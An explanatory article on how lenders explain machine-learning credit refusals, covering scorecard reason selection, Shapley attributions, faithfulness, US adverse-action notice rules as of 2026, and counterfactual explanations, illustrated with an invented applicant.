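# Natural language explanations of machine-learning decisions

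## A rejected loan application and what a stated reason claims

A natural language explanation of a machine-learning decision is an account in ordinary words of why a model produced a particular result. People want one when a model's output determines whether they get something they applied for, such as a loan, a job or a place at a school. They see the result and perhaps a sentence or two of reasons, but they seldom see the model, so they cannot check the reasons against it.

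Consumer lenders have faced this problem longest. Large retail stores and finance companies began scoring applicants with statistical formulas in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

### Points, pass mark and reference

A credit model takes in facts about an applicant, called features, and returns a number. One feature might be the share of her credit limit in use. A factor is a feature, or a group of related features, that a lender can give an applicant as one reason for its decision. The traditional kind of model is the scorecard. Its builder divides a feature into ranges and uses the records of past borrowers to assign points to each range. The Federal Reserve gives the example of credit use above 90 percent, between 50 and 90 percent, and below 50 percent.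 The applicant's score is the sum of her points, and a higher score normally means a lower risk. Each lender sets its own pass mark, the score at or above which it approves an application.

A bank rejects a hypothetical loan applicant because she scores 135 and the pass mark is 195. The table compares her points with the average points of two groups of earlier applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, applicants who just passed | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
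|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in use | 20 | 45 | −25 | 38 | −18 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 | −20 | 70 | −40 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 25 | 40 | −15 | 47 | −22 |
| Late payments | 60 | 65 | −5 | 75 | −15 |
| Total | 135 | 200 | −65 | 230 | −95 |

The applicant is 60 points short, but the total alone does not show which factor is responsible. The score is a sum, so extra points from any factor would have helped her equally. To single out a factor, the bank must compare her with another applicant or a group, called the reference. A factor's attribution is how far it moved a decision's score from the reference score. If the reference is the applicants who just passed, credit in use comes first, with an attribution of −25. If the reference is all applicants, length of credit history comes first, at −40, and credit in use drops to third.

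*Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on notices of refusal, describes both comparisons as acceptable ways to select reasons. People disagree about which one lenders ought to prefer.

If the applicant had been using less than 10 percent of her credit limits, she would have earned 80 points for credit in use instead of 20. Her total would have been 195, and the bank would have approved her. This calculation doesn't require a reference group.

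### Shapley values

Subtraction is enough for the table because a scorecard only adds. Many newer credit models do more than add. In gradient-boosted trees, for instance, which combine many small decision trees, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, explain that a traditional scorecard attaches the same evidence value to credit use of 85 percent whether the applicant has a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments. A boosted model can treat the two differently. The gap due to credit use then has no single size, because it depends on which other features one has already changed.

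The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For a credit decision, the calculation starts with the reference's values for every feature, switches them to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each switch. This is repeated for every possible order of switching. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is switched, taken over all the orders.

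Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the formula along with this description. Let *N* be the set of *n* features and *S* a set of features already switched. Write *v(S)* for the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The attribution of feature *i* is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

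The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Four features can be ordered in 24 ways, and credit in use comes first in six of them, so the empty set gets a weight of one quarter. The weights sum to one. The attributions always sum to the applicant's score minus the reference's.

In a model that only adds points the formula collapses into the table. Suppose the score is a sum of separate terms, *g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)*, one for each feature. Switching feature *i* from the reference's value *rᵢ* to the applicant's value *xᵢ* changes its own term and no other. Whatever *S* contains,

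$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=g_i(x_i)-g_i(r_i)$$

The average of identical numbers is that number, so the Shapley value is the gap in points. For the invented applicant, switching the factors in the order of the table lowers the total from the 200 points of those who just passed to 175, 155, 140 and then 135. In the reverse order, it falls to 195, 180, 160 and then 135. Credit in use lowers the total by 25 points both times. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, derives the same result for additive credit models before turning to harder ones.

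The reference can also be a group. One computes the attribution against each member and averages the results, which for a scorecard gives the gap between the applicant's points and the group's average points. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) recommends this averaging in general and notes that in a linear model a single averaged reference gives the same answer. A scorecard is linear in points but not in the raw features, so averaging the raw features can give a different answer. For example, the group's average credit use may fall in a range that earns more or fewer points than its members earn on average.

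The order in which features are switched matters when they interact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine a model in which a short credit history and high credit use raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Whichever feature switches last gets the whole 4, and the other gets nothing. Averaged over both orders, each gets 2. These add up to the correct total, although no single switch changes the score by 2.

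SHAP, the common software method for computing Shapley values, goes back to Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

### Four steps from model to reader

An explanation goes through four steps to get from the model's arithmetic to the applicant's understanding. Someone computes each input's contribution, selects the reasons, puts them into words, and sends them to the applicant, who reads them. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the others go right.

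Each feature's computed contribution depends on a rule for what the score would be if some features were absent. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only the Shapley value satisfies three reasonable conditions, but their proof takes this rule as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of rule also has consequences. One popular rule averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's remaining values. When Sundararajan and Najmi applied a version of it to a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, it gave attributions to all seven. A lender using this rule could tell an applicant that a feature the model never uses counted against her. Taking the absent values from a reference applicant avoids this error but can cause another, because the mixture of two people's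 values may not describe any real person. For example, the share of a credit limit in use must equal the balance divided by the limit, so Sudjianto and Burakov switch all three values together.

To select the reasons, a lender reduces a list of numbers to a few factors. According to the CFPB commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Which factors are chosen can depend on how the lender groups its features. In a simulated credit card example by Nair and colleagues, two separate measures of overdue debt accounted for 31 and 29 percent of one declined applicant's gap, and the age of her credit accounted for 27 percent. A notice listing the top two features would have repeated essentially the same reason and omitted the age of her credit. After the researchers merged the overlapping features, overdue debt ranked first at 76 percent and credit age second at 30 percent.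 These shares add up to more than 100 percent because her balances slightly reduced the gap.

The choice of reference matters here as well, and the reversal in the invented table also occurs with real models. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of her available credit. Her record and the model stayed the same, but the largest contributor to her shortfall depended on the comparison group. It was the delinquency when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, and credit use when she was compared with passing applicants who had delinquency records more like hers and average credit use of 27 percent.

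A lender may put the model's figures into a template, a fixed sentence with slots for the data, or have a language model write the explanation. A language model can get a value, a ranking or a direction wrong even when the figures it receives are correct. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write up SHAP values for people whom a model had turned down for credit, promotion and the like. In 86 percent of the errors of direction, the text presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. The smaller language models did this to more than half of the favourable features they were given, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it to 3 percent. The error is far from inevitable, but a lender that picks a cheap model may well get it.

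The applicant may take the stated reason to promise more than it does. If the hypothetical applicant is told that credit in use was the main reason, she might pay down her cards until she earned the 45 points typical of people who narrowly passed. She would then score 160 and be refused again. Readers can also trust a well-written explanation more than they should. *State over Tokens* (2025), which concerns the reasoning that language models write out before an answer, warns that an appearance of rationality can raise trust without justifying it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) cites evidence that users rely on such explanations even when they are incorrect.

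### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant: "We declined your application mainly because of your record of late payments."

The letter's sentence about late payments is false, though plausible. Lenders are known to dislike late payments, the scorecard counts them, and her points for them are below average. But they account for only 5 of the 65 points that separate her from applicants who just passed, and 15 of the 95 that separate her from applicants in general. On either comparison, late payments matter least of the four factors.

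An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed for this case, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that researchers often conflated the two and argued for keeping them separate. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since an obviously bad one would at least make the judge cautious. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. The CFPB commentary requires a lender to disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" if the scoring system used it, even where the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

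So asking readers whether an explanation seems right does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. One can at least check a scorecard's explanation by doing the subtraction. But nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

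Even the subtraction requires knowing what the sentence means, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind do not make that clear by themselves. For example, "the main reason was your credit in use" is true if it means that the applicant lost more points on credit use than on any other factor, compared with people who just passed. It is false if the comparison is with all applicants. It is true again if it means that a change in credit use alone could have got her approved, though only a drop below 10 percent would have been enough. The letter that cites late payments is false on both comparisons. It is no better as advice, since she would need 120 points for late payments, twice what she has, to pass by changing that factor alone. People who disagree about whether a reason is faithful may therefore be interpreting it differently.

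### Five views on how to give reasons

One long-standing view, which the CFPB commentary allows for, is that a rule should pick the reasons from the scores and fixed wording should state them. Another is that the applicant should get a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) credit this approach to Wachter and colleagues in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*. Martens and colleagues, whose method Van den Bulck and colleagues extend, want a language model to turn attributions and feature values into a narrative, written in connected prose that an ordinary reader can follow. Cheng and colleagues favour self-explanation. They train a language model to reason about a mortgage application, write the explanation and only then decide, so that the reasons come from the model that makes the decision.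 Cynthia Rudin, whose argument Jacovi and Goldberg report with some caution, holds that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly.

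## The view that reasons should be picked by rule from a fixed list

On this view, before anyone applies, a lender lists one approved phrase for each factor in its model and sets a rule for choosing among them. When the model rejects an applicant, software applies the rule to the applicant's points for each factor and prints the matching phrases. Scoring systems usually report the chosen factors as reason codes, which are short numbers or letters that each stand for one factor. The code 02, for instance, might stand for "length of credit history".

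The argument for this method is mainly that it gives the bank control over the reasons in its notices. Applicants with the same points get the same reasons. A compliance officer can read every phrase before the bank sends its first notice. With 40 phrases, a notice could contain any of 1,560 ordered pairs of reasons, but the officer has only 40 phrases to approve. The software also can't console the applicant or guess at why she built up credit card debt, because the list has no phrases that do so.

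An auditor can also repeat the selection years later. US rules on equal access to credit give applicants five years to bring a civil action, up from two before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A bank that keeps the applicant's points, and the averages it compared them with, can still show in the fourth year why it named credit in use as a reason.

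A rule can still pick a misleading factor, and it will then do so for every applicant with the same points. But an examiner can find the pattern in these errors, and the bank can correct the rule once for everyone.

### How the rule entered US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A creditor that refuses credit, or makes certain other unfavourable decisions, must send the applicant an adverse action notice. The Federal Reserve wrote the regulation, and in 1976 it proposed a definition of the adverse actions that would require a creditor to state its reasons. One of these was refusing to lend in an amount or on terms acceptable to the applicant.

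A loan officer who turns someone down can usually name a reason, but a scorecard produces only a total. Lenders that used scorecards therefore needed to know which of an applicant's lost points to report as reasons for the denial. The Federal Reserve addressed scoring systems in a 1982 interpretation of Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011, and its official commentary now explains how lenders can comply.

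Creditors and consumer advocates have wanted different things from the notice. When the Federal Reserve later revised Regulation B, it received about 750 comments. Industry commenters opposed most of the major changes but suggested adding reasons to the model forms, or clarifying the existing ones, to make compliance easier. Among consumer advocates, the NCRC, a coalition of US community organisations, has called for new notice requirements and for attention to how people can find out whether a lender judged them on incorrect data.

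The CFPB commentary requires a lender to disclose all of its principal reasons for a refusal, meaning the factors that mattered most. Each stated reason must accurately describe something the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer.

Under Regulation B, a lender can't simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards.

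The regulation also comes with sample forms. An older edition of the *Code of Federal Regulations* has ten, including four for notifying applicants of a refusal or other adverse action and one for telling them they have the right to ask for the reasons. The best-known form is a checklist of phrases such as "length of employment", with a blank line for anything else. If none of the phrases is accurate, a lender may not just tick the closest one. The forms' appendix gives the example of a creditor that counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. That creditor must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would misdescribe what it looked at.

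So the law permits a fixed list of phrases, but the list does not determine the reasons. If the model uses a factor that the list doesn't cover, the lender has to add a phrase for it.

### Two notices for one refusal

The CFPB commentary accepts notices that name the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who just passed or for all applicants. The hypothetical applicant gets a different notice depending on which average the bank uses.

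| Number of reasons | Compared with applicants who just passed | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| One | Credit in use | Length of credit history |
| Two | Credit in use, length of credit history | Length of credit history, recent enquiries |
| Three | Credit in use, length of credit history, recent enquiries | Length of credit history, recent enquiries, credit in use |

If the bank gives only two reasons, comparing her with all applicants leaves out credit in use, even though that factor accounts for 25 of the 65 points between her and the people who just passed. Comparing her with those people instead leaves out her recent enquiries. The commentary permits both notices. There is a separate dispute about which comparison is better justified, but the choice matters less if the bank gives a third reason, because both methods then name the same three factors, only in a different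 order.

The bank has to choose one method in advance. If it could switch methods between applicants, it could avoid naming any factor it found awkward, and the approach would lose the consistency that makes it appealing.

The commentary also allows any other method that produces results substantially similar to either of these. This clause matters for boosted trees and other models in which features interact, because they have no table of points to subtract. Shapley values are an obvious candidate, since for a scorecard they equal the gaps that the commentary describes. But the commentary gives no test of similarity, and for a model without points it is unclear what the results would have to be similar to.

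### Choices in building the template

A lender that has chosen its comparison still has many decisions to make, and some of them change which reasons an applicant sees.

The lender first has to group features into factors. If features overlap, a notice can give the same reason twice, as in the example of overdue debt from Nair and colleagues. Splitting a factor can also keep it out of the notice. Suppose the bank split the applicant's 25 missing points for credit in use into 13 for bank cards and 12 for store cards. Length of credit history (20) and recent enquiries (15) would then rank above both, and a notice with two reasons would omit the factor with the most missing points. Grouping the two fixes this, but a group can be too broad. A single factor called "credit history" would cover all four rows of her table and give her almost no information.

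Only factors that counted against the applicant belong in the notice. The commentary's methods ensure this because they select scores that fall below an average. A programmer who sorts attributions by size and forgets the sign will break this rule. If the applicant had earned 95 points for late payments, 30 more than the people who just passed, her good record would have been listed as the main reason for refusing her. One line of code prevents this error, which some language models often make.

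The bank has to judge how many reasons to print, up to about four. A rule that always prints four would list late payments for the hypothetical applicant, because her scorecard has only four factors and she was below average on all of them. The bank could instead print only factors that account for at least a tenth of the gap. That would exclude late payments when she is compared with applicants who just passed, where they make up 8 percent of the gap, but include them when she is compared with all applicants, where they make up 16 percent. The bank should also print the reasons from largest to smallest and tell the reader so, because people are likely to assume that the first reason is the main one.

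Ties need a rule as well. Suppose she had lost 20 points for length of credit history and 20 for recent enquiries, and the notice had room for only one of them. The software might choose alphabetically or by the lower code number, neither of which relates to her application. Since the lender may not leave out a principal reason, it is safer to print both, as long as the total stays at four or below. Near-ties are harder to notice. Under the CFPB commentary, lenders may calculate the averages either while developing the system or while using it. If the bank updated its figures and the average for enquiries among those who just passed rose from 40 to 46, the applicant's gap on enquiries would grow from 15 to 21. Enquiries would then replace length of history as her second reason, even though nothing about her had changed.

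Direction words such as "too short" or "too many" make a phrase far more useful but can also make it false. The risk is small for length of credit history, since a longer history normally earns more points. But a scorecard might take points away both from people with no credit cards and from people with ten, so a fixed phrase like "too many cards" would be wrong for some of those who received it. The software can choose the word by checking whether the ranges that earn more points lie above or below the applicant's own. If they lie on both sides, naming the factor without a direction is safer.

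Showing the applicant's own value lets her check it. If the bank writes that she is using 88 percent of her credit limits but her statements show 38 percent, she knows to dispute the record. The letter has to show the value that the model scored, because a template that fetches her balance on the day the letter goes out may print a number the model didn't use.

Missing data can cause both factual and legal problems for a template. If the template treats a blank as zero, someone with no credit cards reads that she is using 0 percent of her limits. On the legal side, the CFPB commentary lets a lender refuse an application as incomplete if the applicant could have supplied the missing information and the lender has too little to decide on. But if the lender has enough data and decides to refuse, it must give its specific reasons, and "incomplete application" cannot be one of them. A scorecard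 that assigns low points to a blank answer doesn't fit neatly into either case. If an applicant leaves out how long she has been in her job and loses points for it, the bank probably has to write "length of employment", although she lost the points because she left the answer blank. The bank would do better to ask her for the answer before scoring her.

A bank may automatically turn down anyone who is a minor, has declared bankruptcy or has a bad record with that bank, without using the scorecard. It must then disclose that specific factor. If the software ranked the applicant's points instead, it would produce reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. The duty to disclose can arise even before a formal application. If someone asks whether she would qualify for a mortgage and the lender says it would not approve her because of a bankruptcy, the commentary treats this as a refusal.

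Other lenders combine a score with a person's judgement, and the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scorecard and a loan officer turns her down, the reasons must come from the factors the officer reviewed, even if the scorecard also used them. If her score falls in a grey band, neither approved nor refused, and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. A template therefore has to account for which stage made the decision as well as what the points were. Similarly, if a broker sends one notice for several lenders and the notice gives reasons, it must make clear which reasons belong to which lender.

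The commentary sets no reading level. A lender can replace "revolving utilisation" with "credit in use" without changing the meaning, but simpler words sometimes change the claim. "You owe too much" is easier to read than either phrase, but it misdescribes the problem of someone who owes $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit, because she owes very little but uses 90 percent of her credit. A fixed list at least makes such mistakes easy to catch, since the lender can test each phrase on a few readers before anyone receives it.

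### Three versions of the notice

The bank could describe the two largest gaps between the applicant and people who barely passed in any of the following ways. Her whole record is invented, including the figures for her credit use and the age of her credit.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Code phrases | Credit in use. Length of credit history. |
| Phrases with direction | You are using too much of your available credit. Your credit history is too short. |
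| Filled template | You scored 135 points and needed 195. We compared your points with the average for applicants who narrowly passed. You are using 88 percent of your credit limits, which earned you 20 points; their average was 45. Your credit history is 3 years long, which earned you 30 points; their average was 50. |

The code phrases are close to the legal minimum. They are accurate, but an applicant who doesn't know how credit scoring works could read "credit in use" as a complaint that she uses too little. The phrases that state a direction remove that doubt with almost no extra effort. Neither version reveals that the bank compared her with anyone, so she can't tell that another acceptable method would have named different factors.

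The filled template states the comparison and gives the applicant numbers she can check. The bank also has more to get right. Six of the numbers come from her record or the bank's averages, two more are her total and the pass mark, and a mistake in any of them would make the notice false. Some lenders will object to publishing their points because competitors could copy the scorecard and applicants could try to game it. A bank worried about this can leave out the points and keep the 88 percent and the 3 years.

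Even if she raised both factors to the averages given in the fullest version of the notice, she would gain 45 points and reach 180, which is still a refusal. Adding recent enquiries as a third reason would make the notice more informative on this point as well, because matching the average on all three factors would bring her to exactly 195.

### The credit bureau's list

The same notice may contain a second list of reasons, which is easy to mistake for the lender's own. Lenders often buy credit scores from credit bureaus, companies that keep records of people's borrowing. If a lender used such a score in refusing credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if the number of enquiries is one of them.

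The CFPB commentary states that disclosing the key factors behind a credit bureau's score does not satisfy a lender's duty to disclose the principal reasons for its own decision. Mentioning that the lender consulted a credit report is not enough either. If the lender refused an application because the report showed overdue debts, it must tell the applicant that the debts were the reason.

The lists can easily disagree. A bureau's formula might put the hypothetical applicant's late payments first, while the bank's scorecard puts them last. Both lists would be accurate, but a reader who finds "late payments" and "credit in use" a few lines apart is unlikely to realize that the lists explain different things. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) explains that certain model forms include the content both laws require. These forms make compliance simpler, but they don't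 prevent the confusion unless the lender labels each list clearly.

### Whether list phrases are too vague to use

The most common complaint about list phrases is that applicants can't act on them. "Length of residence", for example, doesn't indicate whether the period was too short or too long, how long it was, or how long would be enough. The complaint is true of many notices, but it is a weaker objection to fixed lists themselves, because a lender can put more informative sentences on its list. Lenders that use vague phrases are choosing to do no more than the law requires.

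Research from Fujitsu suggests that a good list could be short. Srinivasan and Chander (2020), in *Generating User-Friendly Explanations for Loan Denials Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, asked online workers to imagine applying for a loan and to describe why a lender might have refused it. Linguists then labelled each description with a broad reason, such as "job", and a specific one, such as "no job", "unstable job" or "limited job history". The dataset has 2,432 sentences but fewer than a hundred distinct reasons, most of which concern credit, jobs, income or debt.

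The researchers also wrote two sentences for each case, one to educate the applicant and one to suggest what she could do. In one pair, the first sentence states that there is a record of outstanding loan payments, and the second asks her to complete them before applying again. The researchers trained a text generator to convert one kind of sentence into the other. When trained without matching pairs, the generator changed the reason. Given a sentence about inconsistent loan payments, it advised the applicant to reconsider the size of the loan. When trained with matching pairs, it advised her to keep up a consistent record of timely payments.

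That experiment is old, and current language models write much better sentences. But the dataset has fewer than a hundred reasons, so a simpler solution looks attractive. A bank could write both sentences for each reason by hand, fewer than 200 in total, with no generator to swap one reason for another.

The same study also contains the best evidence against relying on such a list. The reasons people gave seldom appeared among the features in machine-learning datasets. An applicant may find "unstable job" a satisfying explanation, but if the model only scored the number of months with her current employer, a lender that gave this reason would be claiming something the model never assessed. "A short time in your current job" would be accurate. Srinivasan and Chander conclude that explanations centred on the model are less useful to applicants, but a lender bound by Regulation B must give reasons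 that describe factors it actually scored. It can make those factors easier to understand and build models from features people recognise, but it can't substitute reasons people would prefer. The dataset is also limited as evidence because the workers were imagining a refusal, not responding to one made by a model.

Sentences that recommend an action can also mislead applicants. "Please complete all remaining loan payments" implies that doing so would help, but whether it would help enough depends on the model and the rest of the applicant's record, so it can't be determined when the list is written.

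A fixed list handles interactions between factors less well than it handles vagueness. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model that penalises high credit use and a short credit history only when they occur together. Printing "credit in use" and "length of credit history" as two reasons wrongly suggests that each counted against the applicant separately. The lender could add a phrase for the pair, but 40 factors form 780 pairs, so covering them all would lengthen the list from 40 phrases to 820, and combinations of three would add thousands more. In practice a lender would write phrases for the few combinations that matter most and accept some loss of accuracy elsewhere. The size of that loss depends on how strongly the model's features interact, and for a scorecard there is no loss.

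### US law in December 2026

In 2022 the CFPB stated in a circular that lenders who use complex algorithms still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons, even when the model is opaque. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against relying on the phrases in the sample forms when these did not reflect the actual reasons. The bureau withdrew both circulars in 2025, but the duties they described come from the act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. A rule of April 2026 also left the notice requirements intact. The commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, so a lender that responded to the withdrawal by giving vague reasons would be taking a legal risk.

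On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners on artificial intelligence, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions among other uses, and under it examiners should not treat the technology as a separate category of risk. It is mainly for generative models and for agents that act on their own, and the agency's existing principles on model risk continue to apply to other models. The framework would therefore cover a language model that drafted refusal letters, but it largely excludes a scorecard whose reasons come from a fixed list.

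The framework adds no duty to explain. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that it creates no enforceable standards and leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged. The framework does recognise that a system's complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and it lists explainability as a factor banks could consider when classifying uses by risk. It may have more influence than its legal status implies, because banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

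NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint from Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The group says that AI models can reject creditworthy people without a clear reason and that the guidance does not address this. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already entitles applicants to specific reasons, whatever kind of model the lender uses. The audits would add more, since applicants can't check whether the bank's rule picked the right factors.

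*Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, said in July 2026 that banks should be left to decide their own best uses for new technology. In November, however, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026). The warning bears on fixed lists because a reason can be accurate and still name a factor the lender should not have used. When compliance staff approve the phrase "rental history", they check its wording, so someone else has to check whether the factor is fair. If the record came in a consumer report that contributed to the refusal, the lender must also tell the borrower which company supplied the report.

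Colorado will soon require more than federal law does. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks will have to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show a customer all the data that AI used to deny her a loan or a new account, and give her a way to correct errors. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

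If the hypothetical applicant lived in Colorado and the law covered her bank's model, she would see the data behind all four factors, including the late payments that a notice with two reasons leaves out. She could then find and correct a late payment recorded by mistake. But the data would not be ranked, so she would still depend on the bank's rule to learn which of the four factors counted most against her.

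## The view that applicants should be told what would have changed the decision

An applicant who learns which factors counted against her still doesn't know what would have been enough to get the loan. Supporters of counterfactual explanations want the lender to tell her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses someone with an annual income of £30,000 and tells him he would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

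They argue that such a statement helps in three ways. The man understands that his income made the difference. If he really earns £46,000, he may have grounds to contest the decision, because he knows that the lender has the wrong figure and that correcting it would matter. If £30,000 is right, he knows what income to aim for. He doesn't have to understand the model, which may have millions of parameters, and the lender doesn't have to publish it.

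A counterfactual shows that the model's decision depends on income, but not that a higher income makes people repay their loans. Wachter and colleagues compare this kind of explanation to explaining a person's belief. Someone might trust a colleague only because they think he is a Capricorn, and would stop on learning that he is not. That belief explains the trust, although his birthday has nothing to do with his honesty.

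The hypothetical applicant would have reached exactly the pass mark if her credit use had dropped from 88 percent to below 10 percent. But one of the two lawful notices that give two reasons leaves out credit use, and if the bank sent her that one, she would never learn that it mattered.

### Finding the nearest approved application

Many different changes would have got her approved, so the bank needs a way to choose one. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Let *x* be the application as it stands, *x′* a changed version, *f* the model and *y′* the score to reach, here 195. The search is for the *x′* that solves

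$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the target score, and *d* is the distance between the two applications. In practice, the computer finds the best *x′* for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target. Starting the search from several random points can produce different answers.

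This method suits neural networks, whose scores change smoothly with their inputs. A scorecard's total jumps when an input moves from one range to the next, so the bank would instead try combinations of ranges, which is easy with four factors.

The result depends on how one measures distance, since there is no natural exchange rate between a percentage point of credit use and a year of credit history. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies:

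$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of a feature is the median distance of past applicants from that feature's median value. A change counts as small if the feature varies a lot from person to person. Adding up the absolute changes, rather than their squares, also favours answers that alter only a few features, and such answers are easier to put into a sentence.

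Suppose the applicant has a credit history of 3 years and 3 recent enquiries. On the bank's scorecard, a history of 10 years earns 90 points, no enquiries earns 45, and credit use from 10 to 29 percent earns 60. The table compares three changes that would each have brought her to 195 points. In both sets of past applicants, the MAD for credit history is 5 years. The MAD for credit use is 20 percentage points in set A and 10 in set B, and the MAD for enquiries is 1 in set A and 2 in set B.

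| Change | Distance, set A | Distance, set B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history of 10 years | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Credit use of 9 percent | 3.95 | 7.90 |
| Credit use of 29 percent and no enquiries | 5.95 | 7.40 |

The nearest change in both columns is a longer credit history, which she could get only by waiting seven years. Without that option, the nearest change differs between the two sets of applicants, although her record and the scorecard are the same.

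Wachter and colleagues show that a poor distance measure can produce unrealistic answers. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores, and asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. When they used squared distances without adjusting for scale, one answer required a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the adjusted measure, only the test scores and race changed, not the grades. One Black student would have received an average prediction if he or she had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the test.

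That is useless as advice, but it does show that the network's prediction depended on race. An answer that leaves race out doesn't show that race played no part, because the answers for white students never mentioned it, even though the same network scored those students.

### Limits on what may change

The search can skip changes that an applicant can't make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) built such limits into a method for linear models. Their subject is recourse, a person's ability to get a different decision by changing things within her control. As Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, summarise it, the method solves

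$$\min_{a}\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

Here *a* is a set of changes to the features, *f* equals 1 when the model approves, and *A(x)* contains only the changes this person could make. A bank might exclude changes to age and allow the number of enquiries to fall but not rise. The cost of each change can reflect effort or time instead of how much the feature varies among other people.

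The method can also show that someone has no recourse. If the hypothetical applicant had earned 35 points for late payments instead of 60, her total would have been 110. Cutting her credit use below 10 percent would add 60 points and having no enquiries would add 20, but she would still have only 190. The bank ought to tell such an applicant that no change to these two factors would be enough, so that she doesn't spend a year trying.

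### From the result to a sentence

A template is enough to turn the result into words. The bank could write: "You are using 88 percent of your credit limits. If you had been using less than 10 percent, and everything else in your application had been the same, we would have approved it."

This kind of explanation is unusually easy to check for faithfulness. Someone at the bank can enter 9 percent in place of 88 and run the model again, and this works just as well when features interact.

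But what would have changed a decision may not be what counted against the applicant. An applicant might earn 50 points for credit use, more than the average of 45 among people who just passed, but fall 25 points short of passing because of late payments. Cutting her credit use below 10 percent would earn her 30 more points and the loan. The bank could truthfully tell her so, even though her credit use was already better than that average. In the United States, a bank that gave only this explanation would risk omitting a principal reason for the denial.

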